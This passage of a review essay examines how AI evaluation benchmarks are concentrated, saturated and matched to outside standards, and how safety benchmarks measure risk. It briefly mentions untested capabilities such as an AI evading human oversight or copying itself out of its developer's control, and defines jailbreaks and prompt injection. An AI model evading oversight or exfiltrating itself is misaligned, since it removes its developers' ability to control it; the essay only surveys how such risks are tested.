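A much higher Gini, 0.89, comes from Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. They started from a registry of 248 language-model benchmarks that the company Evidently AI maintains. They gave each benchmark a score based on its citations, c, and on s, the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given it:

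a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 log(1 + s)

Cebrian and colleagues divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions, then added up each institution's shares to get what they call its authority. The 0.89 measures how unequally authority is distributed across 424 institutions. The top institution has about 31% of it, and the top three have nearly half.

The figure therefore describes who makes influential benchmarks, not how often researchers use each one. If one university had made 100 popular benchmarks and researchers used them all equally, authority would be highly concentrated, but the Gini of benchmark use would be 0. The logarithm makes the two quantities differ more, because 10,000 citations count only twice as much as 100. An institution therefore gains more authority from contributing to many moderately cited benchmarks than from making a single one that everybody uses.

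The Gini of 0.89 is also less reliable than it looks. A chart of benchmarks by country has nearly the same Gini, 0.889, while a table of robustness checks for authority starts from 0.675, and Cebrian and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also give the sum of squared shares as 0.042, which implies an effective number of 24 institutions. But a share of 31% alone contributes 0.31² = 0.096 to that sum, so the effective number can't be much above 10. Some of the underlying data are also rough, since a language model inferred the authors' affiliations and "Unknown / unlisted" ranks seventh among the best-connected institutions.

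The general finding is still plausible because it agrees with the result on twelve institutions in the study by Koch and colleagues, which counted actual use. Google is the best-connected institution in the newer data. It is still unclear whether concentration is changing. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that it is falling by roughly 14% a year for benchmarks, but their margin of error includes zero change.

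They also ran a simulation to explore what might reduce concentration. At each step one evaluator arrives. With probability γ the evaluator publishes a new benchmark, and otherwise picks an existing one with a probability proportional to:

A^1.5 · exp(−βO)

A is the benchmark's accumulated authority. O is a debt that grows each time someone reuses the benchmark, and β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused tests. The exponent of 1.5 on A builds in strong cumulative advantage.

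When γ was close to zero, one benchmark held nearly all the authority, however high the penalty for reuse. Once γ reached about 1 in 10,000, the sum of squared shares fell below 0.2, which means an effective number of benchmarks above 5. Raising the penalty made little difference. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that, in their model, the arrival of new benchmarks matters much more than reluctance to reuse old ones.

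The stated rules seem unlikely to produce this result. The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 adds one newcomer on average, and one newcomer can hardly take a field from a single dominant benchmark to more than five. With no penalty for reuse, a newcomer with an authority of 1 that faces a leader with 1,000 has about one chance in 31,600 of being selected at each step. The outcome may depend on starting conditions or units that the description omits. New benchmarks can plausibly reduce concentration, but they must also attract users, and many did not in the tasks that Koch and colleagues studied.

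### A field with too little concentration

Satellite imaging has the opposite problem, with evaluations scattered across many benchmarks. Geospatial foundation models are general-purpose models trained on images of the Earth. Users adapt them to jobs such as mapping crops or floods. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers on these models and found 1,046 evaluations on 401 benchmarks.

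The Gini was 0.51, almost the same as in the five-benchmark example. But the three most popular benchmarks, EuroSAT, NWPU-RESISC45 and AID, together had only 10.6% of the evaluations, compared with 90% for the top three in the example. Every other benchmark therefore had at most a third of that 10.6%, or about 3.5%, so the effective number of benchmarks must be at least 28. The Gini alone does not show that the evaluations were spread this widely.

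Of the 143 papers with usable data, 50 used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Nobody can therefore rank the models from the published results.

Corley and colleagues also found that scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. In 252 cases, at least two papers had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, apparently using the same procedure. Most of the scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points, but in 47 cases they differed by at least 5 points. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, one paper reported a score of 30.1 for the model CROMA and another reported 62.2. Papers often leave out details of how they adapted and tested a model, so it is impossible to tell which differences are errors.

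Some of the scatter probably reflects real variety, because Corley and colleagues pooled many kinds of task, and a model for radar images needs different tests from a model for ordinary photographs. Koch and colleagues measured concentration within each task, so the two Ginis are not directly comparable. Still, the scatter persists when Corley and colleagues look only at major conferences and journals, where 29% of papers use none of the ten most popular benchmarks. They propose a small shared core of benchmarks for each type of data, plus specialised tests. They accept that a fixed core can narrow research and encourage teams to tune their models to it, so they suggest updating it and adding tests from new places and times.

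### Old benchmarks and saturation

Shared benchmarks help to compare models only as long as they can separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best and divided it by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index:

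S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with S at least 0.7.

That number depends heavily on how one estimates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. Treating the test as if it had 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points and an index of 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank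 correlation of 0.92, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the total of 29.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Taken alone, this trend was modest and not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a model that considered many properties together. The other was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.

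Akhtar and colleagues found no significant relationship between citations and saturation after adjusting for benchmark age. This suggests that popularity itself doesn't cause benchmarks to saturate, but they chose mainly benchmarks that were highly cited or had appeared in at least five developers' reports, so their study can't show much about how unpopular ones age. They also found no difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private questions, but only four of the 60 were private.

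A valid test can saturate, meaning it no longer separates the best models, because they have all mastered the task. Researchers can then move on to another test. Saturation becomes a problem when they keep using the saturated test to compare those models, and well-known benchmarks are hard to give up.

### When the popular benchmark is the wrong one

Usage counts cannot show that the favoured benchmarks are the wrong ones, because good, convenient and merely old benchmarks can all have the same counts. The studies above also do not rate benchmarks for ease of measurement. Corley and colleagues come closest when they criticise satellite datasets for often reflecting where labels were convenient to collect, but they did not measure how this affects a dataset's popularity.

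Showing that a popular benchmark is unsuitable requires evidence beyond usage counts. Some comes from graph learning, where models learn from networks such as web pages and the links between them. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected 27,723 results from 885 papers on 111 datasets. One popular group includes three small datasets, Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin. Critics had already identified the group's small size and the overlap between its training and test data as problems.

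Ritzert compared the published results with those of a plain neural network that ignores the links. Methods that use the links should do better on a dataset where the links matter. On Cornell, the plain network's best known result beat every graph-based result in 57.3% of the papers. Taking the best of many published results gives the plain network some advantage, but graph-based methods should still clearly beat it on a useful test of graph learning. Even so, 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five major groups of datasets used the group that includes Cornell, and its popularity was growing. An older collection from TU Dortmund was losing users over the same period, so researchers do abandon some benchmarks.

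A benchmark can also be unsuitable for ethical reasons, which usage counts don't measure. Koch and colleagues found that face recognition research relied on eight main datasets. Two of them, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, have since been withdrawn, the second after serious ethical violations.

Research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently, also favoured a few datasets. Fabris and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* and found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the most popular. Adult uses records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains criminal records from one county in Florida, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants from the 1970s. All three are small tables that anyone can download, which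 probably helped to make them standard. Fabris and colleagues questioned whether they were suitable as general tests of fairness. In German Credit, for example, one variable combines sex with marital status, so some applicants' sex cannot be recovered, yet researchers had used the dataset for years to study sex discrimination.

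## Comparisons of what is tested with outside standards of importance

Researchers compare benchmarks with an outside standard of importance by matching test questions to a list of important things written by someone other than the benchmark makers. They then compare each entry's share of the questions with its importance. Researchers have taken such lists from a legal code, employment statistics and guidance on medical AI. Expert ratings of research priorities could provide another.

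### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice helps developers of the most powerful general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that can contribute to "systemic risk", from offensive hacking to collusion with other AI systems. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 194,955 benchmark questions by which of these 22 properties they tested.

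On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research, all of which matter for keeping AI under human control.

These percentages are averages over six benchmarks, each weighted equally regardless of size. The share for hallucination ranges from 7% in BBQ, a test of social bias, to 93% in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Pooling all the questions gives different results.

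| Property | Questions | Average over six benchmarks | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% | 18.6% |
| Harmful use of capabilities | 1,857 | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one question can test several properties.

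MMLU supplies 59% of the pooled questions. Its count of 115,700 is about eight times the 14,042 questions in the MMLU test itself and appears to include training material distributed with the test. If the test questions have the same mix of labels as the rest, counting only those would cut hallucination's pooled share to about 31% and raise that of bias to about 59%, making bias the most-tested property instead of hallucination.

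The model also applied its labels loosely. It counted 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, since a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues point out that this confuses ignorance with making things up. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, the model labelled 1,852 as tests of harmful use and the same number as tests of hallucination, so it may have applied both labels to the same questions. Academic exam questions reveal little about whether a model would do harm, yet they account for the entire 12.4% average in the table.

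To check the model's labels, experts annotated 597 questions. Their agreement with the model was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a random sample of that size would usually contain none of the 31 hacking questions, so the check is weak evidence of how accurately the model labels rare properties.

The choice of benchmarks matters more than these errors. Prandi and colleagues found 23 benchmarks in the public documents of five leading developers. They kept five and added Humanity's Last Exam, but none of the six was a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities. They excluded coding tests and SecureBio, a biological-risk test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The six benchmarks had no questions on AI research, but this was not true of the whole field, since benchmarks such as MLE-Bench already tested AI agents on machine-learning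 engineering.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies commission confidential tests from groups such as METR. Their evidence supports only the conclusion that a developer can't demonstrate compliance with the Code using famous general benchmarks alone. Judging how well the field tests dangerous capabilities would require reviews of dedicated safety benchmarks.

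They also assigned 17 of the 22 properties to four systemic risks, reporting 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. These figures differ mostly because they count hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. On a strict count, the six benchmarks hardly test either risk. Only 642 questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly, fewer than the 844 counted under loss of control, and 813 of those 844 concern "misalignment", mostly through exam questions about ethical theory.

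### Jobs and wages

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. It uses a government database of 1,016 occupations, grouped into 23 job families, and a list of 41 skills. GPT-5 matched each benchmark task to the job families and skills it involved. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

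Three of the benchmarks, WorkArena, WebShop and ColBench, supply 68% of the 72,342 tasks. To keep large benchmarks from dominating, Wang and colleagues sampled tasks from each one until more added little variety. This left 10,288 tasks, with at most 860 from any benchmark. The method avoids the problem that MMLU causes in the pooled figures above, but it does not account for how often researchers use each benchmark.

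Most of the testing effort went to computer and mathematical jobs, chiefly programming, which account for 7.6% of US employment in the study's figures. Other work done largely on computers received very little, so a lack of computerisation can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks are digital, but management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital but made up 0.3%, and architecture and engineering are 71% digital but made up 0.7%.

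Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", saying that benchmark makers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. Automatic tests can check a piece of code, but a company may need a year to find out whether a manager's plan was good. This explanation is plausible and more specific than anything the usage counts provide, but Wang and colleagues did not rate how easy each task was to measure. Benchmark makers may also choose programming because they understand it well, or because companies want to sell coding tools.

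The eight benchmarks they class as software engineering supply only a quarter of the sampled tasks, so much of the concentration on computer work probably comes from how GPT-5 classified tasks in other benchmarks, such as those on science or web browsing.

The pattern for skills is similar. Tests focus on getting information and working with computers, and rarely on dealing with other people. They still cover 85.4% of the skills on the list, but a skill counts as covered even if only one task involves it. Coverage is more useful for comparing benchmarks of different sizes. The 220 tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, cover 11 of the 23 job families, while WebShop's 12,251 online shopping tasks cover two.

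Wang and colleagues write that the focus on a few skills "crowds out" others, and Prandi and colleagues use the same phrase about hallucination and bias. Neither group observed anyone abandoning one kind of test for another. If a new team publishes 1,000 coding tasks, the share of tasks that cover legal work falls even if legal researchers carry on as before. Unequal shares show neglect relative to the chosen standard, but showing crowding out requires the causal evidence described earlier.

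Even the economic standard requires a choice between counting workers and counting wages. Suppose an economy has 100 carers who earn $30,000 each and 20 managers who earn $200,000 each. Care is five times as important as management when measured by number of workers, but management is a third more important than care when measured by total wages. Wang and colleagues used both measures and found that benchmarks neglect management as well as personal care.

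Neither measure captures the wider usefulness of programming. An agent that writes good software can automate parts of accounting or logistics, so its value may far exceed programmers' share of the workforce. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that general coding tests miss much of the specialised knowledge that other jobs require.

### Use in medicine

A model used in a hospital has to handle real patients' records, which are often incomplete and contradictory. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 and found that only 5% used data from real patient care.

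The most common task, in 44.5% of the studies, was to show medical knowledge, for example by answering licensing-exam questions. Another 19.5% tested diagnosis. Assigning billing codes and writing prescriptions, routine work that a hospital might well want to automate, each appeared in one study (0.2%). Accuracy was a main measure in 95.4% of the studies, while 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity. Only 1.2% examined calibration and uncertainty, which concern whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Doctors need that information to decide when to double-check an answer.

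Ease of measurement could account for much of this. Exam questions are public and have agreed answers, whereas patient records are confidential and may not show which treatment was right. But the review covers little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when exams were a natural place to start. By December 2025, *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) described a shift from tests of knowledge towards tests of practice.

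Studies using real patient records were less rare than the 5% in the broader review, or about 26 studies, might suggest. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) searched specifically for such studies and found 196 from January 2023 to November 2024. The two searches had different rules and dates, so the difference doesn't measure growth.

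Even among those 196 studies, 62.2% tested support for clinical decisions, while 5.6% tested summaries and 5.1% tested communication with patients. Summaries are hard to score because expert review is the accepted standard and doctors can't read every output. Researchers often use automatic measures of text quality instead. Du and colleagues counted 35 such measures, but only three studies had compared any of them with human judgement, and none of the measures compared matched it closely. Researchers must therefore either pay doctors to review summaries or rely on a cheap automatic score that may not reflect quality. This may be why few studies test summaries, although Du and colleagues did not ask researchers how they chose their topics.

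A more recent review, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), sorted 247 studies by the principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Of these studies, 57.9% examined accuracy, 37.7% examined fairness and inclusiveness, and 6.9% examined robustness. Two studies examined privacy, and none examined security. The literature search ended in January 2025, so the review does not cover work from the following year and a half.

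The figure for fairness is more than twice the 15.8% in the earlier review, but it is not good evidence of progress. Matsuoka and colleagues assigned terms such as "concise" and "comprehensive" to fairness and inclusiveness, so a study that rated answers for brevity could count towards it. A language model assigned the categories, and the check on its work compared them with those implied by each study's metrics. This tests consistency but can't reveal a badly defined category.

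The review also selected for ease of measurement. Matsuoka and colleagues extracted data from 761 articles, then dropped 514 that had no original quantitative evaluation or that they could not score reliably. This step would have removed any study that examined privacy through interviews, for instance. The near-absence of privacy and security is probably real, because selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the exact percentages describe only research that produced usable numbers.

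### Expert priorities

If researchers mostly study easy things of little importance, experts should rate many important areas as hard and many unimportant ones as easy. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings that allow a rough test of this. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, each choosing categories that matched their expertise.

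Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". Seventy-six areas received at least three ratings on both statements.

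Experts tended to rate the more important of these 76 areas as more tractable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the published averages for importance and tractability. Only four areas scored at least 3.5 for tractability but 3 or less for importance. One was research on the theoretical limits of transformers, the design behind today's language models. Tests of dangerous capabilities scored highly on both.

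Access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, was an exception, scoring 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. So were securing the supply chain (4.57 and 3.00) and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control (4.00 and 2.75). Most of the areas with the largest gaps involve security engineering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years, so the obstacle may be cost more than difficulty of measurement.

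The correlation is weaker evidence against the streetlight effect than it looks. People who are enthusiastic about their own field may rate it highly on both scales, which alone would create a correlation. Tractability also differs from ease of measurement, but the definition mixes the two by requiring progress to be measurable, so an area that would benefit greatly from $10 million should get a low score if nobody could verify the benefit. Many averages also come from very few respondents. For example, three people gave tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities an average importance of 4.67. If one of them had answered 2 instead of 5, the average would have been 3.67.

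O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their ratings with the number of existing tests. Some of their areas roughly match properties in the Code of Practice, so the question counts from the six general benchmarks allow a partial comparison.

| Subject | Importance | Tractability | Questions in the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 642 |
| CBRN capabilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 17 |
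| Offensive hacking | 4.50 | 4.25 | 31 |
| Automated AI research | too few ratings | too few ratings | 0 |
| Discriminatory bias | too few ratings | too few ratings | 56,249 |

These experts considered tests of CBRN and hacking capabilities both important and feasible, so a belief that progress is impossible probably doesn't explain why famous benchmarks have so few such questions. General benchmarks had other purposes, and many predate today's concern with these risks.

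In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability received too few responses to analyze. They recruited mainly people who had written technical papers, and 84% of those who described their expertise worked in machine learning or computer science. A ranking from this group can't show whether benchmarks devote too much attention to bias.

### Counting questions and weighing them

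These comparisons all count each question as one unit of attention, but questions differ greatly in cost and in what they reveal. One of METR's long programming tasks may reveal more about an agent's autonomy than 1,000 exam questions, but it counts the same as one of them. Extra questions also bring diminishing returns. Cutting a score's standard error to a tenth takes 100 times as many questions, and few safety decisions depend on that extra precision.

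Even with complete agreement on how important each risk is, the ideal shares would not have to match the importance weights. Suppose risk i has weight wᵢ and its test has nᵢ questions, all equally costly and informative. The squared error of each score is roughly proportional to 1/nᵢ, so a designer with a fixed total number of questions might try to minimise:

Σᵢ wᵢ / nᵢ

At the minimum, moving a question from one test to another brings no gain, so wᵢ/nᵢ² is the same for every risk and the best nᵢ is proportional to √wᵢ. A risk 100 times as important as another should therefore get ten times as many questions, but anyone who expected questions to be proportional to importance would wrongly conclude that it was neglected. Other goals lead to other rules, so anyone who compares shares of questions with shares of importance also needs to explain why the two should match.

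People are unlikely to agree on the weights anyway, because the standards can conflict. Wang and colleagues include MLE-Bench among the software-engineering tests they consider overrepresented. But the Code of Practice treats automated AI research as a capability that bears on systemic risk, which is a reason to build more tests like MLE-Bench.

Fairness raises the same difficulty. Bedi and colleagues regard it as neglected in medicine, and the Code lists discriminatory bias as a propensity, but the expert survey defines severe harm by deaths and economic damage. If a medical model gave thousands of patients slightly worse advice because of their ethnicity, the harm might never reach either threshold, and a ranking based on that definition would give tests for such bias little priority.

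## Inventories of safety benchmarks: which risks they test and how

Prandi and colleagues examined six general benchmarks. Several other teams have catalogued dedicated safety tests, recording which risks each test covers and how it produces a score.

### Testing models without their users

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of. They sorted the evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers tests of an AI system on its own, such as those for toxic or biased output. The human interaction layer covers effects on people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a capability test might count a model's false statements, an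 interaction test might check whether readers believe them, and a systemic study might track public trust in the news.

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary by Weidinger and Isaac (2023), reports that 85.6% of the evaluations collected tested capabilities, 9.1% tested human interaction, and 5.3% studied systemic impact. Three-quarters of the evaluations looked at text. The team found four evaluations of audio output and none of video.

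An inventory of only the evaluations one group already knows may be unrepresentative. For a second inventory, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases and developers' documents and found more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. As in the first inventory, few covered anything beyond the model itself. Even well-covered risks had narrow tests. Of 95 evaluations of toxicity and of how models represent social groups, 23% measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders.

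The history of this measure shows how cumulative advantage spread a narrow definition of bias as well as particular datasets. Winogender and WinoBias began as tests of whether a language model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, for example without assuming that "she" is the nurse rather than the doctor. Developers later reused them as general tests of social bias. When researchers wrote new bias tests for image generators, many also chose gender and occupation, although they could have included age, religion or disability.

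Rauh and colleagues link the lack of interaction studies to automated benchmarks, which AI practitioners know and prefer. They also point to limited access, since outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model but can rarely inspect its training data or filters. Both explanations fit the claim that researchers study what is easy to measure. The concentration on text has a simpler explanation, which is that text systems were the first to reach a mass public.

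Some harms can't be detected in a single reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang et al., 2024) describes users who talk to an AI companion every day and gradually change how they feel or make decisions, even though each reply would pass a safety test. Other behaviour, such as a model claiming to have emotions, appears mostly after several turns. The paper cites a small but growing number of studies that follow whole conversations, including one that paired millions of ChatGPT conversation logs with user surveys.

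Tests that are easy to run can still help with such harms if harder studies come first. Ibrahim and colleagues note that once an experiment with people has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on them, researchers can test for that behaviour automatically. The experiment then supports using the automatic test as a proxy for the effect. But static tests of isolated models were still common two years later, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes measuring which harmful tasks a person and a model can accomplish together.

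### Known risks and unforeseen ones

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed inventory, covering 210 safety benchmarks. The paper sorts them by whether the field is aware of a risk and whether it understands that risk. This gives four categories, named after Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known and unknown unknowns.

| Category | What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks | Share |
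|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Predefined risks, such as toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts | 170 | 81% |
| Known unknowns | New instances of an expected failure, such as jailbreaks that a program invents | 33 | 16% |
| Unknown knowns | Failures documented in other research but neglected in safety tests, such as errors on data unlike the training data | 5 | 2% |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw, such as herding among several AI agents | 2 | 1% |

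A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Fixed collections of jailbreaks count as known knowns, while programs that search for new ones count as known unknowns.

The boundaries between categories depend on judgement. For example, Yu and colleagues put AgentDojo among the known unknowns. It tests prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email hijack an AI agent that reads it. Someone else might consider this attack well understood and move the benchmark up a row.

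Two authors first practised on ten items and discussed their disagreements. The team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each set of answers. Checking answers is easier than coding independently and tends to produce more agreement. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks, two experts separately coded 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If safety benchmarks are about as hard to code, many individual labels could change. The main result would still hold if other coders moved 40 of the 170 known knowns to other categories, because 62% of the benchmarks would remain known knowns.

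The sampling method adds some uncertainty to the counts. Yu and colleagues searched major conferences and preprints, then coded papers in batches until new batches revealed no new patterns. This is a sensible way to find every type of benchmark, but the sample may not reflect how common each type is, and they describe their counts as indicative.

Their search also required the word "benchmark", which makes the bottom row less surprising. A benchmark has fixed tasks and a scoring rule, so its makers must usually decide in advance what counts as failure. People are more likely to find unforeseen behaviour by probing a model freely or watching it in use, and an inventory of benchmarks omits most of that work. The small number of unknown knowns is harder to excuse, because researchers already know how to test for those failures.

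Most of the tests are also simple in form. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data and 143 test a single turn in isolation. Only 72 state which risks they leave out.

### From pass rates to risk

Engineers usually describe a risk by how likely it is and how bad the result would be. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly on a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or similar sources.

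A pass rate can rank models in the wrong order because it counts all failures equally. A model that fails 2% of a test's prompts by explaining how to make a bomb scores better than one that fails 5% by being mildly rude.

Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real requests that fall into the category:

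f = (1 − R) × q

R is the refusal rate and q is the category's share of real requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, R comes from the benchmark AIR 2024 and q comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots.

| Category | Refusal rate (R) | Share of requests (q) | Result (f) | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 1 |
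| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.0012 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.0115 | 1,150 |

The model's refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four percentage points, but it would answer nearly ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones.

These figures correct an error in the main text of the paper, which swaps both the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content. With the refusal rates printed there, the formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, but the printed results are 0.0115 and 0.0012. A longer table in the appendix lists the refusal rates under the right headings, and its arithmetic is correct.

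The corrected numbers are still rough. People who agreed to share their conversations with WildChat may not resemble other users, and real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than those in AIR 2024. The calculation also leaves out severity, though one answer that encourages self-harm may do more harm than 1,150 answers to sexual requests. Yu and colleagues don't present it as a precise estimate, but use it to show that accounting for prevalence changes the results.

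They add severity in a worked example about copyright. In a test, 0.6% of jailbreaks asking for copyrighted material succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. They assume that 1% of a platform's 3.65 million yearly requests are such jailbreaks, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim, and that each claim costs $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives an expected cost of about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

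That cost per claim is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it is close to the typical award. Expected loss depends on the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards can raise a great deal. Yu and colleagues report a range of $345 to $2.9 million, two standard deviations either side of the middle. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the yearly liability is nearer $180,000. Most of the expected loss comes from rare, severe outcomes, and a pass rate gives no information about them.

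A regulator could reasonably use estimates of harm weighted by exposure to decide which product to examine first, but they would be a poor guide to which model is safer. Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. On scenarios involving a suicide attempt with injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. But Yu and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, a ratio of about 20, so the average reply from GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better.

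### Vague definitions and shared names

Adding severity or prevalence to a score helps only if the test measures the right property. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers in their review defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They single out alignment benchmarks, 8.1% of the total, for often measuring contested concepts such as "harmlessness". For example, two teams can both claim to measure harmlessness but disagree about whether a model should explain how a historical poison worked.

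Many benchmark makers also choose questions because they are available. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of the benchmarks took all of their questions from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% took some, although elsewhere in the paper they give 27.0% as the total. Their example is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. A safety test that reuses prompts from an older test can inherit a similar bias, and adding more of those prompts will not remove it.

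Only 16.0% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters for small safety tests. If one model fails 4 of 100 prompts and another fails 8, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues report that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, which is compatible with the lower figure because they count disclaimers rather than calculations.

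Safety benchmarks may define metrics with the same name differently, even when each definition is clear. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and compares their metrics. One benchmark's "safety score" measures whether a model keeps forbidden information secret, while another's measures how well a model follows medical ethics. A high refusal rate is good on harmful requests but bad on harmless ones. Attack success rates may count every success or count each attack strategy only once.

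The NESSiE benchmark shows how much the choice of metric can matter. It pairs cases in which a model should withhold information with cases in which it should provide it. A model that always refuses gets every case of the first kind right and every case of the second kind wrong, and the reverse is true of a model that always answers. NESSiE therefore includes a joint score that requires both safety and helpfulness, on which both models score zero.

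### Which safety benchmarks become influential

Solanke placed seven of the 195 benchmarks in the catalogue's "Popular" tier, which is part of a complexity scale that otherwise runs from low to high. A benchmark enters this tier if it is a community standard or has many citations, whatever its complexity. The count of seven depends on the threshold Solanke chose, so it doesn't measure concentration, the share of all use that goes to the leading benchmarks.

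In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of the benchmarks (85%) are only in English, so they are weak evidence about how safely a model behaves in Hindi or Arabic. Solanke also lists 137 code repositories as stale. A stale repository may still work, since a fixed set of prompts can stay the same for years, but changes in the software it depends on can break it.

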